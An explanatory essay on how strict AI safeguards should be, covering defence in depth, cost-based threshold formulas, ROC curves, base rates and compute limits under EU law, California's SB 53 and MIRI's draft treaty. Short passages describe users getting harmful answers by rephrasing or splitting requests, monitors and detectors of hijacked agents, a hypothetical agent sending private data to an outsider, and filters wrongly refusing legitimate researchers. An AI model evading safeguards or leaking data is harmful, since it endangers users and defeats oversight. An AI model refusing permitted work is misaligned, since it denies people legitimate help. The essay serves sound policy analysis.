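# How strict each layer of AI safeguards should be: setting the threshold for "dangerous"

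## Defensive layers, thresholds and the two ways to get them wrong

AI safeguards are the rules, tests and technical barriers by which companies and governments try to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Some apply before a model exists, such as a limit on the size of a training run. Others apply while people use it, such as a filter that blocks instructions for growing a pathogen. Every safeguard has to separate the dangerous from the harmless at a threshold, a value of some measure beyond which a rule applies. If the threshold is too strict, the safeguard stops useful models and honest users, and if it is too lax, serious harm gets through.

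Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, from summarising a contract to writing software. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by AI companies, gives a working definition in *Our mission*. It counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk abilities. A rule written for "frontier models" will therefore cover more capable systems next year than it does now, even if its wording stays the same.

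### From training to use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which companies build these models. The developer first collects and cleans a huge body of data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training, using worked examples and rewards for good answers, and alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. The tests include standard sets of tasks and red-teaming exercises, in which experts act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave.

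Next the developer builds the model into a product with a chat window, web access and often a filter on inputs and outputs. The developer may release the system to its own staff, to customers through an online service, or to anyone as downloadable files. After release, the developer monitors how people use the system and updates it.

Early in this sequence, stopping is cheap, but nobody knows much about what the model will be able to do. The evidence improves later, but stopping then costs more because a leading system takes hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Once the model's files are public, nobody can recall them.

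### Defence in depth

No single safeguard works reliably. Bengio and colleagues point out in the same report that users can sometimes get harmful answers out of a model by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. The usual response is defence in depth, which means using several independent safeguards in a row, each meant to catch what the others miss. People often picture this as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where every slice has holes but few holes run through the whole stack.

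How much protection several layers give depends mostly on whether they fail independently. If three layers each miss one attack in ten and their failures are independent, one attack in a thousand gets past all three, but if every layer misses the same attacks, one in ten still gets through.

Older industries show both cases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of how outsiders could check AI companies, describes how farmers and dairy cooperatives test raw milk, processing plants test it again on arrival, and government inspectors take random samples along the supply chain. These testers use different methods and have different incentives, so if one misses contamination, another has a fair chance of catching it. Aviation also has many layers, but before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, the American regulator had delegated so much that Boeing itself certified 96% of the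 aircraft's parts, which largely reduced two layers of checking to one.

BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, applied the idea to AI in 2025 after more than 50 interviews with people in the field. Its scheme has five layers:

- Prevent: stop rogue, hostile or unsafe actors from building unacceptably dangerous models, by controlling access to computing power, by regulation or by treaty.
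- Detect: find out what a system can do before it causes harm, through capability tests, audits and research into its inner workings.
- Constrain: keep a system under control even if it has dangerous abilities, for instance by making it resist jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around its restrictions.
- Withstand: prepare society for AI-enabled attacks, through biosecurity, cybersecurity and crisis response.
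- Adapt: steer the wider social changes that AI brings, through economic policy and reform of government.

The first four are the subject here. The question of a threshold hardly arises for "adapt", because economic reform does not sort models or requests into dangerous and harmless ones. BlueDot has since shortened the scheme. The course outline in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* has only prevent, constrain and withstand, and its *long list of interventions* puts research into a model's inner workings under "constrain". The older version is more useful for thinking about strictness, because the result that should worry a tester differs from the behaviour that should make an operator shut a model down.

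### What a threshold consists of

A threshold has four parts: a measure, a line on that measure, a consequence for crossing it, and someone who decides whether a case has crossed it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an example with all four from an earlier version of the safety policy of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The measure was how much a model helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model crossed the line if it helped them "significantly". The consequence was that Anthropic had to adopt stricter safeguards, and Anthropic itself decided whether a model had crossed the line.

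The threshold is the weak part because two honest testers could look at the same results and disagree about whether the help was significant. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the policy only 25% for quantifying its thresholds.

A company's promise to do something if a model reaches a stated ability is called an if-then commitment. The promised actions vary a good deal. In the company policies that Bengio and colleagues tabulate, Meta will not release a model at its "high" risk level and will stop developing one at its "critical" level. NVIDIA instead changes who makes the decision. A business unit leader approves a model with a risk score of four, while a model with a score of five goes to an independent committee. No established mechanism exists for checking such decisions before release. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) write in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*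 that the companies' thresholds also differ so much that outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has crossed one or to compare one company's requirements with another's.

The choice of measure gives four main types of threshold, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes.

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model presents systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This number is easy to understand and measure, but it is a poor guide to danger because better algorithms may produce high-risk abilities with less compute. A compute threshold will therefore miss some small, dangerous models and include large, harmless ones. The Frontier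 Model Forum would use it at best as a first filter.

A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do. The Forum's example is giving clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. This is closer to the harm, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) objects that a capability is still only a stand-in for risk, because it doesn't show how likely or how severe the harm would be. Likelihood and severity depend on who has access to the model and what else a person would need, such as laboratory materials.

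To set an outcome threshold, a developer first names a catastrophe it will not accept, such as an epidemic from an engineered virus, and then writes down scenarios in which someone uses a model to cause it. Testers then assess whether the model would make one of those scenarios possible when nothing else would. The Forum cites Meta's approach of February 2025 as the template for this method.

A risk threshold directly sets the acceptable probability and size of a harm, as when aviation regulators set a tolerable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. In principle it is the best of the four, because it measures what people care about. But AI lacks the good data and well-understood failures that aviation has, so most companies have settled on capability thresholds, which are easier to measure than risk and more informative than compute.

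Many developers look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. This is often reasonable, since a model that repeats a library book adds little danger. But the baseline moves. If every company compares its new model with its rivals' latest, each release can add almost nothing while the total danger keeps climbing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* likens this pattern to the slow boiling of a frog.

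### False alarms and misses

A safeguard can treat something harmless as dangerous, which is a false alarm (a false positive in statistics), or treat something dangerous as harmless, which is a miss (a false negative). A policy is over-restrictive if it produces too many false alarms and under-restrictive if it produces too many misses.

Suppose a company runs a classifier, a program that scores each request for danger and blocks those above a threshold. Out of 1,000 requests, ten come from people who plan harm. A low threshold blocks nine of those ten, along with 80 honest users. A higher one blocks only ten honest users but lets four of the ten planners through. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Reducing both requires a better classifier, whose scores separate the two groups more cleanly. The right threshold for a given classifier depends on how common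 real danger is and how much harm each kind of error does.

Some errors are much easier to see than others. A student whose chemistry question is refused will complain the same day, while a miss may stay hidden until the harm happens, and perhaps after that. Bengio and colleagues warn that the risk may still be high when red-teamers find no problem, because they often miss flaws. False alarms can also go unnoticed, for example when one stops a company from training a useful model and nobody complains about the loss.

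In 2025, several developers applied stronger safeguards to new models when their tests could not rule out that the models had crossed a capability threshold. They preferred a possible false alarm to a possible miss. Governments face a slower version of the same problem, which the report by Bengio and colleagues calls the "evidence dilemma": acting early can entrench rules that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to harm.

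What counts as an error depends on what somebody is judging, because "dangerous" does not mean the same thing at every layer.

Developers have to predict whether a training run is dangerous before the model exists. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on limits to training. The limits would be based partly on log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. On this view, a run can be too dangerous just because nobody could supervise the model it produces, even if nobody can say what that model would do.

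How dangerous a finished model is depends on what it would enable someone to do if it had no safeguards. The wording of a request often does not show whether answering it would be dangerous. A question about the weak points of a country's defences against biological attack could come from a health official or from an attacker. Someone can also ask in one conversation how to reach a car's ignition switch and in another which wires to join. A person repairing an old car could reasonably ask either question, but the two answers together explain how to steal a car.

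Once AI systems work as agents, carrying out tasks on a computer by themselves, their actions can be dangerous, depending on the effects and on whether anyone authorised them. For example, deleting a database is routine on a test machine but may be disastrous on a live one.

| What somebody judges | A false alarm | A miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | A government blocks a model that would have been harmless | A developer trains a model that it cannot monitor |
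| Model | A company withholds a model that adds nothing to what attackers can already do | Testers overlook an ability that attackers later find |
| Request | A filter turns away a vaccine researcher | A filter lets through a harmful question split into innocent parts |
| Action | A monitor halts an agent that is doing its assigned work | An agent sends private data to an outsider and no alert sounds |

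A judgment at one layer does not determine the judgment at the next. A model well past a capability threshold may still receive mostly harmless requests, so a filter that treated every request as dangerous would be useless.

### Two fixed points and the space between

BlueDot Impact expects people to disagree fiercely about where to set the threshold for "dangerous" in each of its five layers. It thinks most people would agree that nobody should prevent the training of today's frontier language models, and that nobody should train massively superhuman AI with no guardrails. It concludes that the real debate about the layers is "how thick each one should be".

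The note cites no survey to support "most", and the strategies raised in BlueDot's interviews ranged from central government control of AI training to fully decentralised training in a more resilient society. The first position is disputed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of training below today's frontier, while people kept the current AI applications that are safe. Their view is not obscure, since BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* lists the draft as optional reading.

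The meaning of the first position also changes over time. When BlueDot wrote the note, "today's frontier" meant the models of 2025. Anyone who renews the same promise each year for the best models at the time will not stop anything until the second position applies.

That second position has support inside the industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed Pachocki's call for common limits, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). But "massively superhuman" is not a measure, and abilities do not rise evenly. Pachocki says that an OpenAI model has begun to answer long-standing open questions in mathematics, and a system can do that while remaining unremarkable at other work. Someone still has to decide which abilities count, how much is too much, and what a developer must have in place before going further. Those decisions,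 and nearly every real dispute about how strict a safeguard should be, fall in the wide gap between the two positions.

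## Calculating a single threshold from the costs of each error

The simplest way to place a threshold in that gap is to assign a cost to each kind of error and choose the threshold with the lowest expected total cost. Doctors, weather forecasters and banks have all used versions of this method.

Suppose a safeguard can either intervene in a case or let it pass, and let p be the probability that the case is dangerous. A false alarm costs C, a miss costs L, and a correct decision costs nothing. The costs need not be money. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, also counts wasted time and the severity of an illness. The rule then takes four steps:

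1. Intervening is a mistake only if the case is harmless, which has probability 1 − p. Its expected cost is (1 − p) × C.
2. Letting the case pass is a mistake only if the case is dangerous. Its expected cost is p × L.
3. Intervening is therefore cheaper when (1 − p) × C < p × L.
4. Adding p × C to both sides gives C < p × (C + L), so the safeguard should intervene when **p > C / (C + L)**.

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1%, and the safeguard should stop many cases that are almost certainly harmless. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The threshold can also be above one half. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) considers software that decides whether a donated kidney should stay in the normal order of allocation. Wrongly keeping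 it there is treated as twice as bad as wrongly moving it, so the software should keep the kidney in the normal order only if it is at least two-thirds likely to belong there.

Medicine uses the same formula with different symbols. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates Pauker and Kassirer's model, in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one.

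Weather forecasters often write the same rule as C / L because they measure the cost of a miss from a different baseline. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this version to Aesop's shepherd boy. Six villagers would each lose an hour's work, worth $10, by running to help, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, so the boy should shout if the chance of a wolf exceeds $60 / $600, or 10%. The villagers lose the $60 even when the wolf is real, so a miss costs them only L − C more than a correct alarm does. Replacing L with L − C turns C / (C + L) into C / L. Elkan warns that people easily make mistakes by measuring different costs from different baselines.

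The formula also works backwards, from a threshold to the relative badness of each error. Someone who blocks requests at a 10% probability of harm is treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, even if they have never thought about it. This is a useful check on people who set a threshold but refuse to quantify how bad a catastrophe would be.

### The ROC curve

A classifier's score may not be a reliable probability. Elkan notes that one common type of classifier tends to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. An operator then has to use data to find which score corresponds to the threshold in the formula.

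The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is the standard way to show the choice of threshold. It plots the share of positive cases that a test catches against the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags, and each point on the curve corresponds to one threshold (MedCalc, *ROC curve analysis*).

Suppose the scores of harmless cases form a bell curve around −1 and those of dangerous cases form one around +1, both with a standard deviation of 1. With a better test, the two averages are further apart, at −2 and +2. The table shows each test's results at three thresholds.

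| Flag every score above | Weaker test | Better test |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Catches 97.7% of dangerous cases, flags 50% of harmless ones | Catches 99.9%, flags 15.9% |
| 0 | Catches 84.1%, flags 15.9% | Catches 97.7%, flags 2.3% |
| +1 | Catches 50%, flags 2.3% | Catches 84.1%, flags 0.1% |

Moving down a column trades one error for the other, and moving across a row to the better test reduces both. Swets, Dawes and Monahan, in *Better Decisions through Science*, treat these as two separate ways to improve yes-or-no decisions and complain that many fields use neither.

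The area under the curve summarises how good the test is across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random dangerous case scores higher than a random harmless one, which is about 92% for the weaker test here and 99.8% for the better one. But it doesn't help the operator choose a threshold. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", and argues that an operator should accept more false alarms from the same detector when the stakes rise.

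### When danger is rare

The ROC curve also leaves out how common harmful requests are. When they are rare, even a filter with low error rates can be wrong about most of the requests it flags. Suppose an AI system receives a million requests, ten of them harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On average, it will catch 9.5 of the ten harmful requests and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags will be correct.

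A detector that is wrong on 0.1% of harmless requests can be wrong in far more than 0.1% of its flags when harmless cases vastly outnumber harmful ones. Most people find this surprising because they confuse the two rates. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a milder example from content moderation, where a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is enough to make about half of all detections wrong if 0.1% of posts break a rule. Detectors of hijacked AI agents have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that a detector with a respectable area under the curve, 0.879, would be right in only 0.4% of its alerts if one case in 1,000 were an attack.

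The easiest improvement is usually to reduce false alarms. If the filter in the example caught every harmful request, it would stop only half a request more per million. If it instead wrongly flagged only 0.01% of harmless requests, it would block 900 fewer innocent users, and the share of its flags that were correct would rise to almost 9%.

Still, a filter can be well worth having even if more than 99% of the requests it flags are harmless. Suppose a false alarm costs $1 for a moment's annoyance, and a miss costs $1 million. The threshold is then about a one-in-a-million chance of harm. A flagged request has a nearly 1% chance of being harmful, thousands of times the threshold. The next table compares the filter with doing nothing and with blocking every request, for three possible costs of a miss.

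| Cost of a miss | No filter | Filter | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $500 | about $1,000 | about $1 million |
| $1 million | $10 million | about $0.5 million | about $1 million |
| $10 million | $100 million | about $5 million | about $1 million |

When a miss costs $50, the filter costs more than it saves. It breaks even at about $105 a miss, because it creates about 105 false alarms for each harmful request it stops. Strangely, in the last row, where a miss costs $10 million, even the half a request that slips through is so expensive that closing the whole service looks like the best choice.

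That result assumes that a false alarm always costs $1. A user may just rephrase the question after one wrongful refusal, but will leave if every request is wrongly refused, and losing a million users costs much more than slightly annoying a million users. The assumption also fails if the filter turns away vaccine researchers and each refusal costs $10,000 in delayed work. The filter then costs more than it saves, even if each miss costs $1 million.

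### The fire-alarm model

The blog post *When Should the Fire Alarm Go Off* combines the costs, the base rate and the quality of the test in one model. Its example is a building with sprinklers. Running the sprinklers costs T, whether or not there is a fire, and a fire without sprinklers costs D. The operator sees only a measurement, such as the amount of smoke, and must choose the level t at which the sprinklers come on.

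Let q be the probability of a fire, f(t) the frequency of a reading of t during fires, and h(t) its frequency at other times. Writing out the expected cost and setting its derivative to zero gives the best threshold as the reading at which

f(t) / h(t) = (1 − q) / (q × (D/T − 1)).

The left side measures how strongly a reading points to a fire, and the right side is how strong that evidence must be to turn on the sprinklers. As fires become more likely or more destructive, the right side shrinks, so the sprinklers should come on at a fainter sign of smoke.

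With the weaker test from the first table, if 1% of cases are fires and a fire costs 100 times as much as running the sprinklers, the best threshold is 0. The sprinklers then come on in 84% of fires and 16% of harmless cases. If a fire costs 1,000 times as much, the best threshold drops to −1.16, and they come on in 98% of fires and 56% of harmless cases. At 10,000 times, they should come on in about 90% of harmless cases, so with a mediocre test and very high stakes, the best policy is close to leaving the sprinklers on permanently.

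The post then covers the case where the operator misjudges the odds of a fire by a factor of 20. Over a wide range of costs and odds, underestimating can do far more damage than overestimating, especially when a fire is unlikely but ruinous. When 1% of cases are fires and a missed fire costs 1,000 times as much as running the sprinklers, the best threshold has an expected cost of 0.72 T per case. Overestimating the odds twentyfold raises that to 0.95 T, and underestimating them twentyfold raises it to 2.65 T. Overestimating does less damage because at worst the operator runs the sprinklers every time, at a cost of T per case, whereas underestimating can lead to losing the building.

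This is a good argument for erring towards caution, but some of that caution comes from the model's assumptions. The post's model covers only disasters that cost at least as much as the precaution. It also assumes that the precaution always works and that its cost stays the same however often the alarm goes off.

Roulston and Smith drop one of those assumptions by allowing for people who ignore warnings that are too often false. If acting costs 1% of the potential loss, the standard threshold is a 1% chance of disaster. In their model, the best threshold rises to about 30% when users are moderately impatient with false alarms and confident forecasts are fairly common, and using it cuts expected costs by more than half. The gain is under 5% when confident forecasts are rare and users respond only to near-certainty. The effect matters for any alarm that a person has to act on. An automatic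 filter keeps blocking requests however many false alarms it has raised, although the users it annoys may go elsewhere.

### Different levels of proof for different diseases

Drug approval is a rare case in which researchers have used data to estimate the harm from each error. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug that does not work or reject one that does. Trials conventionally allow an ineffective drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the limit that would minimise expected harm to patients.

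The earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), which has the same title, sets out the method in detail. They assume that a drug either works to a specified degree or does nothing except cause side effects, and they give each possibility a 50% chance. They set the harm of a useless drug at 0.07 per patient, an estimate from American data on the adverse effects of medical treatment. The harm of rejecting a good drug is the severity of the disease on a scale from 0 to 1, which they calculate from deaths and years lived with disability. They also count the harm of the trial itself, since patients in it may take a useless drug while everyone else waits for a good one. Then they search for the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected cost. The results for six of their 25 diseases are:

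| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By this standard, the usual 2.5% threshold is far too strict for the deadliest diseases and slightly too lax for the milder ones.

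These percentages are points on an ROC curve, not the probability that a particular drug is useless. The cost rule gives how likely a drug must be to be useless before the regulator should reject it. If "danger" means a useless drug, rejecting a good drug is the false alarm (cost C) and approving a useless one is the miss (cost L). For pancreatic cancer, C / (C + L) is 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.07), so the regulator should reject a drug only if it is more than 91% likely to be useless. For prostate cancer, the cutoff is about 42%.

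Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculate what kind of disease would justify a conventional trial, with a 2.5% false-positive rate and a 90% chance of detecting a working drug. That design would be best for a disease with a severity of just 0.02 and about 17,500 patients, and few of the diseases that kill many people fit that description.

The weak point is the 50% prior, which nobody knows precisely. If drugs for pancreatic cancer had a 60% chance of working, the optimal chance of passing a useless one would nearly double, from 27.9% to 51.2%. A laxer standard could also attract weaker drugs into trials, which would lower the prior that justified it. And the single figure of 0.07 for side effects is crude, because some cancer drugs are much more toxic than others.

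The threshold also depends on whose costs are counted. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from a free-market think tank, argues that the FDA has an incentive to delay drugs because newspapers write about the victims of bad drugs, while people who die for lack of a good one lie in "an invisible graveyard". An AI company may have the opposite bias, since it loses customers directly when it refuses them but shares the harm of a catastrophe with everyone else. Each could apply the cost rule correctly to its own costs and still set a threshold that is bad for society.

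*FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) covers methods that combine prior probabilities with trial results, but the first approach to trial design it proposes is still to calibrate the trial to the rate at which useless drugs pass.

### What the rule needs

Applying the rule requires the costs of both errors. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) tests whether AI models recognize this. One exercise describes a failing student and gives the cost of doing nothing if the student is about to drop out, but not the cost of an unnecessary intervention. The correct answer is to report a probability, point out the missing cost and make no decision, because the threshold can't be calculated without it.

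The probability is often harder to get. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how many harmless answers in a row a tester needs before acting on the evidence. With a loss ratio of 100 to 1, a tester who starts out undecided between two rates of harmful answers, one twice the other, needs 915 harmless answers if the higher rate is 1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. Better attacks greatly reduce the number of tests needed. If a red team would break 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones, three independent failures to break a model would be enough. But nobody knows those two percentages for a new kind of model either, so choosing a threshold without known probabilities requires other arguments.

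The loss also has to be bounded. As L grows, C / (C + L) approaches zero, and with an infinite loss any probability above zero justifies intervention. The rule then treats a request for a cake recipe the same as a request for a pathogen, because neither has a probability of exactly zero. A finite but enormous loss is also a problem, because the decision depends on whether someone guessed a trillion dollars or a quadrillion.

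Finally, the rule works best for errors that people can undo, because it compares acting now with not acting now and leaves out the value of learning something first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) partly fixes this by using two thresholds. A doctor should do nothing below the lower one, treat at once above the upper one, and order a further test only between them, where the test is worth its risks. Montazerhodjat and Lo mention staggered approval, in which a regulator doesn't have to approve or reject a drug in a single decision. An AI company can do something similar by giving a model to a few customers and withdrawing it if problems appear, but it can't undo publishing the model's files. Waiting can also be irreversible, as it is for a patient with pancreatic cancer, so the permanence of one error settles the choice only if the other error can be repaired.

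## Limits on training set by computing power

The cost rule requires a probability of danger, and developers have almost no evidence on which to base one before a training run starts. They do know roughly how many operations the run will take, because they have to budget for the chips.

Most rules about training count FLOP. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) compares possible measures by when someone can first know them. Developers can estimate training compute before the run, but they get test results only after it and user numbers only after release. This timing matters because a regulator can hardly require care in choosing the training data if the developer learns only after release that the rule applied.

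Engineers also have fairly settled ways of counting compute, and the owner of a data centre may be able to check a developer's figure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) prefers compute to tests because testers look for dangers that somebody has already thought of, so a clean result doesn't rule out others. A FLOP count doesn't depend on which dangers people have thought of, but it doesn't measure danger.

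### Duties in Europe and California

Neither the European Union nor California forbids a training run because of its size. Developers who cross the threshold take on extra duties.

The EU has two training-compute thresholds. According to Digital Magazin's *Neu*, a German guide to the rules, a model counts as general-purpose from 10²³ FLOP if it can do many kinds of work, rather than only forecasting weather or transcribing speech. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the presumption of systemic risk begins at 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also put a smaller model in the systemic-risk class, according to the copy of its guidelines published by PPC Land (2025).

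*ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) describes how providers' duties differ when a model carries systemic risk. Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, respect copyright and summarise the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, attack them in tests, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks. Releasing a model under an open licence removes some of the basic duties, but only if the model doesn't carry systemic risk.

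These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The amendments of July 2026 gave companies more time to meet other parts of the Act, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that they didn't postpone the duties for general-purpose models. In October the Commission was reviewing information from more than 30 companies about their safety measures, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Its requests for this information were not accusations that the companies had broken the law.

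California's SB 53 has been in effect since 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the law defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. The law firm ZwillGen notes that every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report with each new release. Other duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Legislators raised that figure from $100 million to address objections to the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

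The revenue test is questionable. Bommasani and colleagues warned against judging AI developers by ordinary measures of company size, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and possibly risky models. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $100 million, which investors could give to a company with hardly any revenue. That company would escape the heavier duties even if its model were the most dangerous in the state.

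### A ban above 10²⁴ FLOP

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a real ban. It believes that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Its draft treaty, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out article by article, has three thresholds:

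- Above 10²² FLOP, a developer must hand over its code and a compute estimate, and show inspectors its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only training methods from an approved list.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, nobody may carry out post-training, which here includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement.
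- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model at all. The treaty's technical body can grant exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

The middle threshold exists because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of those models are public, so nobody can stop people from using them, but governments could still prevent anyone from greatly improving them.

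Scher and colleagues measure hardware in Nvidia H100 chips. Under the treaty, any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to move to a monitored site. One H100 can do up to 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them can do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that speed, they would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and at half speed the run would take about four years.

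The next table shows the thresholds on one scale. The costs rise in proportion to computing power, starting from MIRI's figure of about $1 million for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Training compute | What happens there | Time on 16 H100s at full speed | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI's monitoring begins | 1 week | $10,000 |
| 10²³ | MIRI bans further post-training; the EU may count a model as general-purpose | 10 weeks | $100,000 |
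| 10²⁴ | MIRI bans all training | 2 years | $1 million |
| 10²⁵ | The EU presumes systemic risk | 20 years | $10 million |
| 10²⁶ | California's frontier duties begin | 200 years | $100 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4 | 1,000 years | $500 million |

Grok 4, released in 2025, used about 500 times as much compute as MIRI would allow. MIRI's limit is strict even by the standards of people who want a treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify a number. Al Ramiah and colleagues use 10²⁵ as an example. Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals would license or monitor training above 10²⁵ but ban it only above 10²⁷, so neither would have banned a run the size of Grok 4's.

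### The driver in the fog

MIRI explains in a separate post that it wants the world to have the most advanced AI that doesn't substantially raise the risk of catastrophe. It chose such a low limit because nobody knows how much compute that allows. Forecasters can use scaling laws to predict how a model's error on text falls as compute grows, but they would still have to connect that error to a real ability, such as doing AI research unaided. Scaling laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly.

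MIRI proposes a limit on training compute far below today's frontier, even though it says that today's frontier models "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense". By "dangerous" it means able to become, or quickly build, a superintelligence beyond human control. MIRI compares developing AI to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and argues that the driver should slam on the brakes.

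The comparison to driving toward a cliff fits training runs larger than any so far. It fits a limit of 10²⁴ less well, because developers have already used 500 times that much computing power without causing a catastrophe. Stopping at the current scale would mean a limit near the computing power used to train Grok 4, whereas MIRI is asking developers to return to a much smaller scale.

One reason for this is that the agreement might take effect only one or two years after the proposal, and by then a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a better model than it does today. Another is that current models may be close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies have said they can't rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

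Waiting for clearer evidence is also risky. Scher and colleagues point out that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe, governments have to control its use as well as further training. That would require much more intrusive monitoring, and the controls may fail if the model's files have leaked.

These are good reasons for a safety margin. How large a margin 10²⁴ provides depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve.

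### How fast better algorithms erode a limit

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to build a model of a given ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how to measure this progress directly, by finding a later model that matches an earlier one and comparing how much compute each took. The researchers had too few suitable models of different sizes to tell whether progress is equally fast for small and large runs. That uncertainty matters a good deal for a treaty that relies on the same trend at 10²² and 10²⁶.

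*The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times less compute needed each year. Scher and colleagues use 3, although MIRI says in its post that the recent trend looks much faster. The table shows how three rates would affect MIRI's limit.

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | A run of 10²⁴ in two years would match a run today of | Time until 10²⁴ is enough to match Grok 4 | Time until 10²² is enough to match a 10²⁴ model of today |
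|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 10²⁶ | 2.7 years | 2 years |
| 60 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |

At the slowest rate, MIRI's limit would still be about 55 times below Grok 4 after two years, so it looks very cautious. At the fastest rate, a legal run would by then be equivalent to seven Grok 4 runs, and the limit would have no safety margin. Any rate above roughly 22 would eliminate the margin within two years.

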